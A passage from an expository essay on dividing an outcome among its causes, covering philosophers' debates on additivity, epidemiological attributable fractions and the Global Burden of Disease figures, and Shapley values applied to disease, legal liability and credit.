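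In Northcott's other example, the causes have a common currency, but it does not determine their shares of the outcome. Two lightning bolts strike a pool of chemicals at the same moment. Suppose the larger delivers 50 units of energy and the smaller 40, and a reaction needs 80. The larger bolt supplies 56 per cent of the energy. But the reaction either happens or does not, and neither bolt would have triggered it alone, so Northcott sees no reason to credit more of it to the larger one.

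Northcott thinks the key question is whether at least one cause could produce some of the effect by itself, a condition he calls separability. Separability is enough for comparing effects but not for assigning shares. In the cohort, asbestos alone produces 4 extra cases and smoking alone produces 9, so the two are separable, but 21 cases still belong to neither in particular.

### Forty particles from each source

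Sober describes a case in which Jane gets 40 "height particles" from her genes and 40 from her environment. Her height increases with the number of particles up to 50 and then falls, so the effects of the two sources do not add. Sober holds that each source still contributed equally, and that additivity is therefore not necessary to say how much each cause contributed.

Suppose each of the first 50 particles adds 4 centimetres to Jane's height and each one after that subtracts 1.5. With 80 particles, Jane is 200 − 45 = 155 centimetres tall. With 40, she would be 160. Half of the particles certainly came from her genes. But if half of her height is also due to her genes, they are responsible for 77.5 centimetres, even though she would be 5 centimetres taller without the particles they supplied.

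The half looks more natural than it is because the numbers are equal. Suppose instead that 50 particles come from her genes and 10 from her environment, which makes her 185 centimetres tall. By count, the environment is responsible for a sixth of her height, or about 31 centimetres. But that figure doesn't correspond to anything in the case. The environment would have produced 40 centimetres on its own, and given her genes, it makes her 15 centimetres shorter.

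Sober might be defended on the grounds that the particles are identical, so each must be credited with an equal share of the height, but this assumes that the height can be divided among them at all. The length and width of a square are also alike in every relevant way, and it does not follow that half the area is due to its length.

So Sober has to give up the claim that the particles apportion the *height*. Counting them shows how many came from each source, but this apportions the height only if every particle adds the same amount, which would make the two sources additive. Northcott makes much the same point in a footnote, arguing that height particles would help only if they had separable effects on the final height.

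Hall, too, has to concede that even if an outcome can't be divided among its causes, it may result from a quantity that can, and that this quantity can be worth knowing. If two machines expose a worker to radiation, the doses add even when the risk of illness is not proportional to the dose. A safety inspector could truthfully report that one machine delivered three quarters of the dose, but not that it caused three quarters of the harm.

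### Additive effects without a zero

The corn table is perfectly additive, but Sober would still deny that we can use it to work out how much of the 145-centimetre plant's height is due to its strain. As with the taps, the share depends on the baseline. The strain adds 10 centimetres, which is 14 per cent of the extra height above a Cheap plant on Green fertiliser and 25 per cent of the extra height above a Cheap plant on FastGro.

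The obvious zero for fertiliser is to use none, but a plant with no strain would have no genes, and there would be no plant. If we added a row for "no genes" to the table, every entry in it would be zero, and the table would no longer be additive. The causes are additive among the nine combinations a farmer can choose from, but not when we compare them with their absence, where they behave like the sides of a rectangle.

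Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, explains why biologists think it meaningless to divide an individual's traits between genes and environment. Northcott argues that they tacitly compare a plant with one that has no genes and with one that has no environment, and each comparison attributes the plant's whole height to the missing factor. Other comparisons attribute unequal amounts to genes and environment, and Northcott sees nothing wrong with them as long as we state what we are comparing the plant with.

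He illustrates this with a farmer who starts with equal numbers of three breeds and three fertilisers, in a table with the same gaps as the corn. Putting the best fertiliser on half the plants and splitting the rest equally between the other two would raise the average height by 7.5 units. Planting the best breed on two thirds of the land and splitting the rest equally would raise it by 2.5. But a smaller improvement in fertiliser (40 per cent best, 30 per cent each of the others) would add 3 units, while planting only the best breed would add 5. The farmer needs to know the gain from each available option, which an additive table gives.

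Additivity is sufficient for dividing the difference between an outcome and a chosen baseline among the causes. This requires no common currency, and Sober should accept it. But additivity does not determine each cause's share of the full 145 centimetres, and no fact about the plant makes Cheap corn on Green fertiliser the right baseline. This limits Hall's thesis, because the question he discusses in *Measuring the Global Burden of Disease* is what percentage of a given outcome each cause contributed, not what percentage of the excess over a baseline.

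A common currency can help here, because amounts often have a zero that nobody has to choose. The force from gravity could be zero, and so could the number of particles Jane's genes send her. This may be why the particle case seems much clearer than the corn case, although both are additive.

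## How epidemiology attributes disease

Northcott argues that anyone who credits a plant's height to its strain should say which other strain they are comparing it with. Epidemiologists already state the alternative when they attribute disease to a risk factor. *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*, the paper on risk factors from the 2015 round of the Global Burden of Disease study, defines the *attributable burden* of a risk as the reduction in today's burden that would have been possible if past exposure had followed a specified alternative. This is a removal effect, so the burdens of different risk factors need not add up to the total burden.

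*Taking multi-morbidity into account when attributing DALYs to risk factors* contrasts this approach with one that counts every piece of ill health only once, and so has to split a disease that needs two causes between them. (Some epidemiologists do want such a split, and average a factor's effect over every order of removal to get one.)

The definition is also about the past. The 2015 paper separates attributable burden from *avoidable burden*, the future ill health that people could prevent by changing their exposure now. For example, Hay and colleagues attribute 2.6 per cent of the world's DALYs in 2023 to lead, but its effects on the heart and blood vessels largely reflect lead that people absorbed before governments removed it from petrol and that has stayed in their bones. Ending all exposure now would therefore not prevent the full 2.6 per cent.

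### One cause for each death

The Global Burden of Disease study attributes ill health to diseases by one method and to risk factors by another. For diseases it uses *categorical attribution*, which assigns each death and each DALY exactly one cause from the International Classification of Diseases. If 100 people die with both HIV and tuberculosis, all 100 deaths count as HIV deaths and none as tuberculosis deaths. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* (Wang 2026) traces the method to death certificates, on which doctors had to enter a single cause.

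Totals by disease therefore sum to 100 per cent by rule. Hay and colleagues assign 64.3 per cent of the 2.80 billion DALYs they estimate for 2023 to non-communicable diseases such as cancer, 24.3 per cent to infections and to maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions, and 11.4 per cent to injuries. The percentages depend on what the researchers count. *Public health round-up*, a news digest, reports a World Health Organization estimate that non-communicable diseases caused 74 per cent of deaths in 2023. Infections and complications of birth kill many people young, so they account for a larger share of DALYs than of deaths.

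These percentages are shares only because the study counts each death once. A different coding rule would move the 100 deaths from HIV to tuberculosis, even though the patients were the same. A disease's total also doesn't predict what would happen without the disease. Wang points out that if malaria parasites vanished, global DALYs would not fall by exactly the 1.9 per cent that the study assigns to malaria, because some of the people saved would have road accidents or develop diabetes.

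Wang accepts that the method makes the estimates intuitive and that the deaths from all causes add up to the number of people who died. If the HIV and tuberculosis programmes could both count the same 100 patients, the total would be 100 deaths too high. But Wang objects that the list contains only causes "close to the body", which leaves no room in the totals for smoking or poverty.

### Comparing exposure with a minimum

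The Global Burden of Disease study uses *comparative risk assessment* to estimate how much disease is due to smoking and other risk factors. Researchers compare the burden of disease under the population's actual exposure with the burden under an alternative exposure. In this study, the alternative is the level of exposure that would minimise the risk. Murray and colleagues (2003) set out the method's conceptual framework in *Comparative quantification of health risks*.

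*Global burden of type 2 diabetes attributable to secondhand smoke* (Guo, Yu and Zhu, 2025) describes how researchers estimate the share of disease due to a risk factor. They select the diseases for which there is good enough evidence that the risk factor matters. For each disease they estimate the *relative risk*, the risk in exposed people divided by the risk in unexposed people. They then estimate how many people are exposed, choose the minimum-risk level of exposure and calculate the attributable fraction. Finally, they multiply this fraction by the total burden of the disease, which comes from categorical attribution. Categorical attribution counts a death from HIV and tuberculosis as an HIV death, so the death can be attributed to risk factors for HIV but not to those for tuberculosis.

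If a proportion p of the population is exposed and the relative risk is RR, the attributable fraction is

AF = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

The 1 in the denominator stands for the risk of an unexposed person, and p(RR − 1) is the extra risk from the exposure, averaged over the whole population. The fraction is the extra risk divided by the total risk.

Guo and colleagues cite a 22 per cent higher risk of type 2 diabetes among people exposed to secondhand smoke, a relative risk of 1.22. Suppose, using invented figures, that 4,000 people in a town of 10,000 are exposed and that 10 per cent of unexposed people develop the disease.

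| | People | Risk | Cases | Cases without the smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unexposed** | 6,000 | 10% | 600 | 600 |
| **Exposed** | 4,000 | 12.2% | 488 | 400 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | | 1,088 | 1,000 |

Without the smoke there would be 88 fewer cases, or 8.1 per cent of the 1,088. The formula gives the same answer, since 0.4 × 0.22 = 0.088 and 0.088/1.088 = 0.081. (Guo and colleagues print it with a bracket in the wrong place. Read literally, their version would make 200 per cent of the disease attributable to any harmful exposure.)

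For something like blood pressure, which everybody has, researchers average the relative risk over the whole range of levels:

AF = (average RR now − average RR at the minimum-risk level) / average RR now

The minimum can be higher than the lowest level imaginable. *The Expanding Burden of Elevated Blood Pressure in China* lists four standards: the theoretical, plausible, feasible and cost-effective minimum. Under the feasible minimum, if the town could at most halve the number of people exposed, it would prevent 44 cases, and the fraction would be 4.0 per cent. Hay and colleagues use the theoretical minimum. For smoking, this follows from the definition of the risk factor, but for others they have to estimate it from data about the risk at different levels. The choice of baseline, which made the shares of the two taps ambiguous, also affects attributable fractions, but epidemiologists publish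 the baseline as part of the method.

### Combining several risk factors

To find out how much disease is attributable to several risk factors at once, epidemiologists multiply the fractions that would be left. Suppose one factor multiplies a person's risk by R₁, another multiplies it by R₂, and both together multiply it by R₁ × R₂. Suppose also that people exposed to one factor are no more likely than anyone else to be exposed to the other. The average risk in the population, as a multiple of an unexposed person's risk, is then

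(1 + p₁(R₁ − 1)) × (1 + p₂(R₂ − 1))

Removing the first factor turns the first bracket into 1, so the proportion of cases left is 1/(1 + p₁(R₁ − 1)), which equals 1 − AF₁. Removing the second factor as well leaves (1 − AF₁)(1 − AF₂). For any number of factors, the joint attributable fraction is

AF (joint) = 1 − (1 − AF₁)(1 − AF₂) … (1 − AFₙ)

The American heart disease figures are 47.2 per cent for blood pressure, 38.6 per cent for diet and 28.5 per cent for LDL cholesterol. Multiplying the shares not attributed to each cause gives 0.528 × 0.614 × 0.715 = 0.232, so the three together would account for 77 per cent.

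Even 77 per cent is too high, because a poor diet does some of its harm by raising blood pressure and cholesterol, and the formula counts that harm under diet and again under the other two. *Low- and middle-income countries demonstrate rapid growth of type 2 diabetes* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) gives the correction. Before combining the factors, researchers reduce each one's fraction by the part of its effect that passes through another factor in the set. If half of diet's effect worked through blood pressure and cholesterol (an invented proportion), diet's fraction would fall from 38.6 to 19.3 per cent, and the joint figure would fall to 70 per cent.

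The share of a risk factor's effect that passes through another factor is an estimate and can change. Hay and colleagues include 165 pathways in which one factor acts through another. In earlier rounds, lead was modelled as affecting ischaemic heart disease only by raising blood pressure, whereas in the 2023 round they estimate its effect on the disease directly.

In Liu and colleagues' figures, type 2 diabetes killed 1.47 million people in 2019. The deaths attributable to each of 13 risk factors, from high body mass index to a diet low in nuts and seeds, sum to 1.72 million, about 250,000 more than the actual total. The joint formula, which multiplies together the fractions of deaths that would remain without each factor, gives roughly 1.08 million, even before correcting for factors that act through each other.

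The formula depends on the two assumptions made at the start of the derivation. To see what happens if exposures cluster, imagine that half of a population smokes, half eats badly, and each habit doubles the risk of a disease. The joint formula gives 56 per cent. The true figure is 60 per cent if the smokers are exactly the people who eat badly, and 50 per cent if nobody does both. These errors are noticeable but not huge.

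The other assumption, that risks multiply, matters more for Hall's argument. Liu and colleagues defend it by citing validation studies in which multiplying the fractions matched the true combined risk. But if risks multiply, the causes are not additive. Measured in multiples of an unexposed person's risk, the solo effects are R₁ − 1 and R₂ − 1, and the interaction is (R₁ − 1)(R₂ − 1), which is above zero whenever both factors are harmful. So Hall and the epidemiologists agree that these causes interact, but Hall infers that the question of shares has no answer, while the epidemiologists calculate what would happen if the causes were removed together.

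Relative risks multiply only approximately. In the cohort of smokers and asbestos workers, asbestos alone multiplies the risk by 5 and smoking alone by 10. Both together multiply it by 35, compared with 50 if the effects were multiplicative and 14 if they were additive. This discrepancy hardly affects the joint fraction. When everyone has both exposures, the formula gives 98 per cent, and the correct answer is 97.

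### The figures for 2023

Hay and colleagues attribute 8.4 per cent of the world's DALYs in 2023 to high systolic blood pressure, the leading risk factor. The next largest risk factors are particulate air pollution (8.2 per cent), smoking (5.8), high blood sugar (5.8), and low birthweight and premature birth (5.2). The order of the top two is uncertain because their uncertainty intervals overlap, running from 6.9 to 10.0 per cent for blood pressure and from 6.7 to 9.7 for air pollution.

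All 88 risk factors together account for 45.5 per cent. The separate shares of the nine largest sum to 47.8 per cent, and those of the 25 largest to about 70 per cent. The separate shares of the study's three broad groups of risk factors also sum to more than 45.5 per cent.

| Risk factors | DALYs in 2023 (millions) | Percentage of all DALYs |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural (such as smoking and diet) | 808 | 28.9 |
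| Metabolic (such as blood pressure and blood sugar) | 507 | 18.1 |
| Environmental and occupational (such as air pollution) | 445 | 16.0 |
| **Sum of the three groups** | **1,760** | **63.0** |
| **All risk factors jointly** | **1,270** | **45.5** |

The sum is 490 million DALYs larger than the joint figure, and Hay and colleagues plot where the difference comes from. About 861 million DALYs are attributable to one group only, 329 million to two groups, and 81 million to all three. Adding up the groups counts the 329 million twice and the 81 million three times. Of the 329 million, 129 million are attributable to behavioural and metabolic risks but not environmental ones. Either better habits or better control of blood pressure and blood sugar could have prevented this loss, so it counts in both rows, just as the 21 people who needed both exposures counted in both removal effects.

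The other 54.5 per cent is the burden that would remain if all 88 risk factors were at their minimum, not the part due to genes, ageing or bad luck. Genes and ageing presumably contributed to much of the 45.5 per cent as well, since not everyone with high blood pressure has a stroke.

### Forcing the causes to sum to 100 per cent

The epidemiologist Nancy Krieger thinks her colleagues have often made this kind of mistake. In *Health equity and the fallacy of treating causes of population health* (2017), she complains that the error persists although clear refutations go back 80 years. She blames the idea that causation divides into nature and nurture, so that whatever is not due to one must be due to the other.

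Phenylketonuria, a standard textbook case, shows the problem with this idea. Children who inherit the disorder cannot break down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins. They suffer brain damage on an ordinary diet but mostly avoid it on a special diet. Either different genes or a different diet would have prevented all of the damage, so 100 per cent of it is attributable to genes and 100 per cent to diet.

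One of Krieger's examples is *The causes of cancer* (1981), in which Richard Doll and Richard Peto estimated how many American cancer deaths were avoidable. They attributed about 35 per cent of the deaths to diet, 30 per cent to tobacco and a few per cent each to factors such as occupation and pollution, for a total of nearly 100 per cent. Pollution could still be a major cause even though about two thirds of the deaths were attributed to diet and tobacco, because many of the people whom tobacco killed might also have survived with cleaner air or safer work. Discovering that pollution caused more deaths would not reduce the number that less smoking could prevent.

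In Doll and Peto's defence, they gave a range of 10 to 70 per cent for diet, and the top of that range would have taken the total far above 100, so they did not make the numbers fit. Kenneth Rothman and Sander Greenland, in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (2005), report that Doll and Peto knew a cancer could have several causes but set this difficulty aside, and that Peto later accepted that the fractions could sum to more than 100 per cent. A reading list from the National Academies includes the study among works that "explicitly or implicitly" add the fractions up to 100, and "implicitly" seems fair. Krieger's criticism is right about the table as a whole but does not refute the individual figures. The 30 per cent for tobacco is a claim about what would happen without tobacco, so it can be true whatever the other rows contain.

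The defence works less well for another of Krieger's targets, a 2015 article in *Science* that led to headlines about two thirds of cancers being bad luck. Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein found that the number of times a tissue's stem cells divide explains about two thirds of the variation in cancer risk between tissues, on a logarithmic scale. Lewontin's objection to the analysis of variance applies here. If a poison multiplied the risk in every tissue by ten, the differences in log risk between tissues would not change, so cell division would still explain two thirds of the variation, even though 90 per cent of all cancers would be attributable to the poison.

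*Social Determinants of Health* (2017), an American Medical Association article, similarly calls claims such as "social conditions explain half of the variation in health" "neither correct nor incorrect" but incomplete, because the answer depends on which variation somebody wants to explain.

Krieger's third example is the website County Health Rankings, whose model of health gives 40 per cent to social and economic factors, 30 to health behaviours, 20 to clinical care and 10 to the physical environment. Weights in a scoring system have to sum to 100, which is fine if they are only used to rank counties. But people are wrong to quote the 20 per cent as the share of health that medicine produces. A county without clinical care would lose much more than a fifth of its health in an epidemic, and perhaps less in a year without one.

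### Deaths prevented and deaths hastened

Even a single attributable fraction is not the proportion of deaths that an exposure caused. One reason is that researchers usually cannot tell which deaths it caused. Aflatoxin, a poison from mould on crops, can cause liver cancer, but *Methodological Framework for World Health Organization Estimates of the Global Burden* notes that nobody can tell whether it caused a particular case. Researchers can attribute liver cancers to aflatoxin only across a group of people.

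A further reason, which Greenland and James Robins set out in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (1988), is that an exposure can hasten a death that would have happened anyway. They distinguish the *excess fraction*, the proportion of cases that would not have occurred by a given time without the exposure, from the *etiologic fraction*, the proportion of cases in which the exposure played a causal role, including those it only brought forward. ("Etiologic" means to do with the causes of disease.)

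Suppose 640 old people are exposed to a pollutant that doubles their risk of dying, from 25 to 50 per cent per decade, for two decades. Everyone who survives those two decades dies in the third.

| Deaths among 640 people | First decade | Second decade | Third decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the pollutant** | 160 | 120 | 360 |
| **With the pollutant** | 320 | 160 | 160 |

After one decade, 320 people have died instead of 160, so the excess fraction is 50 per cent. After two decades, the excess is 200 deaths out of 480, or 42 per cent. After three decades it is zero, because all 640 people would have died by then without the pollutant too. The pollutant still did harm, since twice as many people died in the first decade as would have died without it.

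The etiologic fraction does not vanish in this way, but we cannot calculate it from the table. By the end of the second decade, 480 people have died instead of 280, so the pollutant must have hastened at least 200 deaths. It may have hastened all 640, if it shortened everyone's life by a few weeks or years. To decide between these possibilities, we would need to know how the pollutant kills and whom it affects, which even a perfect record of deaths in both histories would not show.

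Epidemiologists who report "premature" or "attributable" deaths usually do a third calculation, in which they take the relative risk R among people still alive and attribute (R − 1)/R of the deaths to the exposure. James Hammitt and colleagues call this share the hazard fraction in *Premature Deaths, Statistical Lives, and Years of Life Lost* (2020). In the example, R is 2 in the first two decades, so half of the deaths in each are attributable, for a total of 160 + 80 = 240. But only 40 more people die in the second decade than would have without the pollutant, because it had already killed some of those who would have died then.

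The number of attributable deaths can be larger or much smaller than the number of deaths that an exposure hastened. Hammitt and colleagues show that the etiologic fraction, the proportion of deaths that the exposure hastened, can be as high as 100 per cent and as low as 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the hazard fraction. If air pollution raised the risk of dying by 10 per cent, the hazard fraction would be 9 per cent, but the etiologic fraction could be anything from about 3 to 100 per cent.

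The same problem affects the estimate that 223,000 American heart disease deaths were attributable to high blood pressure. If everyone had had low blood pressure for decades, more old people would have been alive at the start of 2023, and some of them would have died of heart disease that year. The figure therefore works better as a comparison among the people who were actually alive than as a comparison with a country that had never had high blood pressure.

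Hammitt and colleagues find that the total number of life years lost is easier to establish than the number of deaths. If we place each death in the example at the middle of its decade, the 640 people live a total of 11,600 further years without the pollutant and 8,000 with it, a loss of 3,600 years. That total is the same whether 200 people lost an average of 18 years each or all 640 lost an average of between five and six. But we can't use the data to divide the 3,600 years by age or cause of death.

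## The case for Shapley values

Epidemiologists who want percentages that sum to the whole can borrow a rule from game theory, the mathematical study of competition and cooperation. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley considered people who can earn more together than apart. Suppose one trader would earn £4 alone and another £9, but as partners they would earn £34. Game theorists call the amount a group could earn its *worth*. Shapley asked how valuable taking part is to each person, given only the worth of every possible group.

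In the cohort of 1,000 people, asbestos corresponds to the first trader, smoking to the second, and the extra lung cancers to the traders' earnings. Epidemiologists apply Shapley's rule to causes by treating each cause as a partner and the excess v(S) as the worth of the group S. The *Shapley value* of a cause is its share of the excess under this rule.

### Averaging over every order

If the partners joined one at a time and each kept the resulting increase in earnings, each trader would do much better by joining second. Shapley's rule gives each partner the average of what they would get across all possible joining orders.

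| Order of introduction | Asbestos | Smoking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking first | 25 | 9 | 34 |
| Asbestos first | 4 | 30 | 34 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **14.5** | **19.5** | **34** |

Of the 35 cases in the cohort, 56 per cent are then due to smoking, 41 per cent to asbestos and 3 per cent to the background.

With two causes, the Shapley value lies halfway between the solo effect and the removal effect, so each cause gets its solo effect plus half the interaction. Asbestos gets 4 + 10.5 cases and smoking gets 9 + 10.5. When causes are additive, the interaction is zero and each Shapley value equals the solo effect. Hall and the defenders of Shapley values therefore agree about the two taps and disagree only about what to do with the 21 interaction cases.

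For n causes, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry has a formula that is equivalent to

φ(i) = the sum, over every set S that leaves out i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the causes in S come before cause i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the causes before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, out of n! orders in all. The second bracket is what i adds when the causes in S are already present.

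The earlier example shows how the weights work. Its causes A, B and C had removal effects that happened to sum to the excess of 20. The weights for A are as follows.

| Causes already present | Weight | What A adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 9 |
| B | 1/6 | 11 |
| C | 1/6 | 9 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 10 |

The weighted average is 9.67. The same calculation gives 6.67 for B and 3.67 for C, and the three sum to 20. A quicker way to get these numbers is to split every interaction equally among the causes that take part in it. A gets its solo effect of 9, half of the +2 it shares with B, and a third of the −1 that all three share. *Multiple Interacting Risk Factors*, an article on dividing risks, reports this equivalence for attributable risk and concludes that the problem comes down to choosing meaningful weights for the interactions. It considers equal weights and weights proportional to each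 factor's own risk.

### Four conditions that only one rule meets

Shapley did not simply propose the average and hope that people would find it fair. He listed conditions that a good division should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. In the usual modern version there are four:

1. The shares sum to the worth of the whole group.
2. Two partners who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
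3. A partner who never adds anything gets nothing.
4. If the same partners take part in two games, their shares in the combined game are the sums of their shares in the two.

The fourth condition concerns adding outcomes together, unlike additivity, which concerns how causes combine within one outcome. For disease, it means that the number of cases attributed to smoking across two towns is the number attributed to it in the first plus the number in the second.

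The cohort illustrates why only one division satisfies these conditions. Divide the 34 extra cases into three games: one in which asbestos produces 4 cases whether or not people smoke, one in which smoking produces 9 whether or not people work with asbestos, and one in which the two exposures produce 21 together and none apart. In the first game, smoking never adds anything, so it gets nothing and asbestos gets all 4. In the second, smoking gets all 9 for the same reason. In the third, the exposures are interchangeable, so each gets 10.5. By the fourth condition, we can add these results, which gives 14.5 for asbestos and 19.5 for smoking. The proof for any number of causes works the same way, with one such game for every set of causes.

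The argument needs very few imaginary games unrelated to lung cancer. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that it is enough to apply the conditions to the game in question, the smaller games that arise when only some of the partners take part, and sums and differences of these. The third game above is one of these differences, because it is the whole game minus the first two.

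Uniqueness means that anyone who accepts all four conditions has to accept 14.5 and 19.5. It gives no reason to accept the conditions, and Hall doubts that shares of causal responsibility have to obey them. Kargin (2003) notes in *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value* that relaxing any one condition allows infinitely many other rules. The table shows one such rule for each condition.

| Rule | Asbestos | Smoking | Condition it breaks |
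|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 14.5 | 19.5 | None |
| Removal effects | 25 | 30 | Shares sum to the whole |
| Always introduce asbestos first | 4 | 30 | Equal partners get equal shares |
| Half of the excess each | 17 | 17 | A partner who adds nothing gets nothing |
| In proportion to solo effects | 10.5 | 23.5 | Shares add across games |

The last rule is probably the most tempting because it gives more of the interaction to the exposure that is more dangerous alone, but its result can change when cohorts are pooled. Suppose that in a second cohort asbestos adds 9 cases, smoking adds 4 and there is no interaction. Applied to each cohort separately, the rule gives asbestos 10.5 + 9 = 19.5 cases. If we pool the cohorts first, the solo effects are 13 each, the total is 47, and asbestos gets 23.5. A national figure for asbestos could therefore differ from the sum of the regional ones, which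 a statistician would find awkward.

### From games to disease

Cox (1985), in *A New Measure of Attributable Risk for Public Health Applications*, applied this reasoning to health, to divide a risk among the factors that jointly produce it. This is especially difficult when the factors interact. Drawing on game theory, he stated three "axioms" of risk accounting and defended his method as the only one that satisfies them.

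Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller, who were interested in prevention, arrived at the same kind of average in 1995. They began with the *sequential attributable fraction*, the further proportion of cases that would be prevented by removing one more risk factor after certain others. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* summarises their example of chronic cough, in which removing smoking would prevent 41.2 per cent of cases and removing both smoking and dust at work would prevent 51.2 per cent. Dust therefore accounts for 10.0 per cent of cases if smoking is removed first.

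Dust accounts for more if it is removed first. The formula for combining attributable fractions implies that dust alone would account for about 17.0 per cent, since 1 − 0.488/0.588 = 0.170, leaving 34.2 per cent for smoking. Eide and Gefeller's *average attributable fraction* is the mean over all orders of removal. Here it is about 37.7 per cent for smoking and 13.5 per cent for dust, which sum to 51.2 per cent. This is a Shapley value, because every order of removal is the reverse of an order of introduction.

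In *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals for cohort and case-control studies*, Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016) defend the average because ordinary attributable fractions can sum to more than 1, and sequential ones depend on an order that may be arbitrary. They say that even for heart disease, researchers find it hard to put the risk factors in sequence because many occur at the same time.

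The first point matters for the Global Burden of Disease study because its three broad groups of risk factors overlap. With Shapley values, behavioural and metabolic risks would each get half of the 129 million DALYs that the study counts under both, and the three groups would add up to the joint figure of 1,270 million.

Ferguson and colleagues also reduce the amount of computation needed. Twelve risk factors can be removed in 479,001,600 different orders, but what a factor adds depends only on which others have already been removed, not on their order. The 4,096 entries of the outcome function are therefore enough. With many more factors even this is too slow, so they average over a random sample of orders.

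Gefeller also worked on the game-theoretic derivation. He and a colleague, Land, used the Shapley value to divide the risk of a heart attack in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Partitioning Attributable Risks in Epidemiology* (1997). According to Kargin, the rate of heart attacks would be 77 per cent lower without smoking and abnormal levels of three kinds of cholesterol. The Shapley value assigns 40.5 percentage points of this reduction to LDL cholesterol, 21.1 to smoking, 8.0 to VLDL and 7.4 to HDL.

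Kargin also measures how much each factor's contribution varies with the order in which the factors are added. For smoking, the standard deviation is 11 points, so the 21.1 is an average of quite different numbers. Kargin calls this variation uncertainty and uses it in a test of statistical significance. That seems misleading, because the variation would remain even with perfect data. It comes from the interactions and would be zero if the causes were additive. In the cohort of smokers and asbestos workers, the standard deviation is 10.5 cases for each exposure, exactly half the interaction.

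Researchers also use Shapley values to divide a change over time among its causes. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Global Disease Burden Attributable to Ambient Air Pollution*, estimate that deaths attributable to fine particles in outdoor air rose from 2.2 million in 1990 to 4.3 million in 2020. They divide the increase among four drivers: population growth, ageing, the underlying death rate and exposure to pollution. They change the drivers from their 1990 levels to their 2020 levels one at a time, and average each driver's effect over every possible order.

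The order matters because the drivers multiply one another. Suppose a country's population doubles from 10 to 20 million while its death rate from pollution rises from 2 to 3 per 1,000. Deaths rise from 20,000 to 60,000. If the population changes first, it adds 20,000 deaths, and if it changes second, it adds 30,000. Its Shapley value is the average, 25,000, which leaves 15,000 of the increase for the death rate.

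| Driver | Change in deaths from particles (millions) | Percentage of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing | +1.4 | 68.8 |
| Population growth | +1.3 | 62.1 |
| Exposure to particles | +0.8 | 37.4 |
| Underlying death rate | −1.4 | −68.2 |

The amounts sum to the 2.1 million increase. As with the reservoir and its drain, percentages are an odd way to present them, because one driver is negative and the other three sum to 168 per cent. The positive figure for exposure is also surprising, since Jiang and colleagues report that the average concentration of particles people breathed fell from 36.5 to 32.5 micrograms per cubic metre. A poor outcome function can produce misleading Shapley values.

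### Causes that back each other up

In all these diseases, two causes together do more than either alone, or one makes the other worse. Defenders of Shapley values also argue from cases where either cause would have been enough. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss a standard legal example. Rosaria and Vincenzo each leave a campfire burning. The two fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge that either would have destroyed alone.

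Courts often apply the *but-for test*, under which an act caused the harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The lodge would have burned without Rosaria's fire, and also without Vincenzo's, so neither fire passes the test and both removal effects are zero, even though carelessness burned the lodge. The Shapley value attributes half of the harm to each of them, because whichever fire comes first in the order destroys the lodge, and each comes first in half of the orders.

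In another of the examples, Able, Baker and Charlie lean on a parked car at the same moment and push it over a cliff. Any two of them could have done it, but none could have done it alone, so each person's solo effect and removal effect are zero. In the Shapley calculation, the second person to arrive tips the car over. Each person is second in a third of the orders, so each bears a third of the damage.

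The rule also covers cases where the shares are unequal. Suppose that Able is stronger, so that the car falls if Able pushes with either of the others but not if Baker and Charlie push without Able. Able then gets credit in the four of six orders where Able doesn't come first, for a share of 2/3. Baker and Charlie get 1/6 each. For Ferey and Dehez, the main lesson is that someone can contribute to a harm without being necessary for it, as Baker and Charlie each do here. They propose the Shapley value as a benchmark when one wrongdoer has paid the victim in full and wants the others to pay their parts.

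Courts may not want to divide the damage equally between a careless party and a reckless one. The American Law Institute's guide to the law of accidents and injuries, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, recommends dividing the damage first by causation and then by responsibility. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), Ferey and Dehez show that this procedure corresponds to a *weighted* Shapley value. If a judge applied it to the cohort and thought the employer who exposed people to asbestos twice as blameworthy as the smokers, 14 of the 21 joint cases would be assigned to asbestos and 7 to smoking, for totals of 18 and 16. The weights come from a judgement about fault, so this defence of Shapley values as a way to share damages does not require finding a causal fact that fixes the shares.

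Sempere makes a similar case about credit for good results. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so it would have existed without either of them, and both removal effects are zero. Each gets half the credit under Shapley's rule. The opposite problem arises when Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. Each can truthfully say that without their gift the 15 units would not exist, so together they claim 30. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each. (Sempere also recommends Shapley values for choosing between projects, which is a further claim.)

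Sempere also worries about strategic timing. If credit went to whoever completed the project, Alice could wait until Bob had given and then claim all 15 units. In a larger example, a state government vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders, which would be useless without the vaccination programme, raise the number to 3.5 million. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations, whichever was ready first. People might credit the charity with the whole half million because it came second, but they might have credited the government if the charity had been ready first and waiting.

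That number depends on how many participants there are, as Sempere acknowledges. If we count the government as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's value falls to about 45,000, although nothing about the reminders or the vaccinations has changed. Nor does the rule treat rivals for the same job gently. When an organisation can hire one of two equally good applicants, it gets 2/3 of the credit for the work and the applicants get 1/6 each, the same numbers as Able, Baker and Charlie. With n applicants, the organisation gets n/(n + 1). (Sempere guesses (n − 1)/n, but his own figures for one, two and three applicants fit the larger fraction.)

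### What a group of causes is worth

The calculations so far assume that we know what each group of causes would produce. Researchers usually have only records of what happened. The obvious estimate, the average outcome among people who have the features in the group, can give credit to features that cause nothing.

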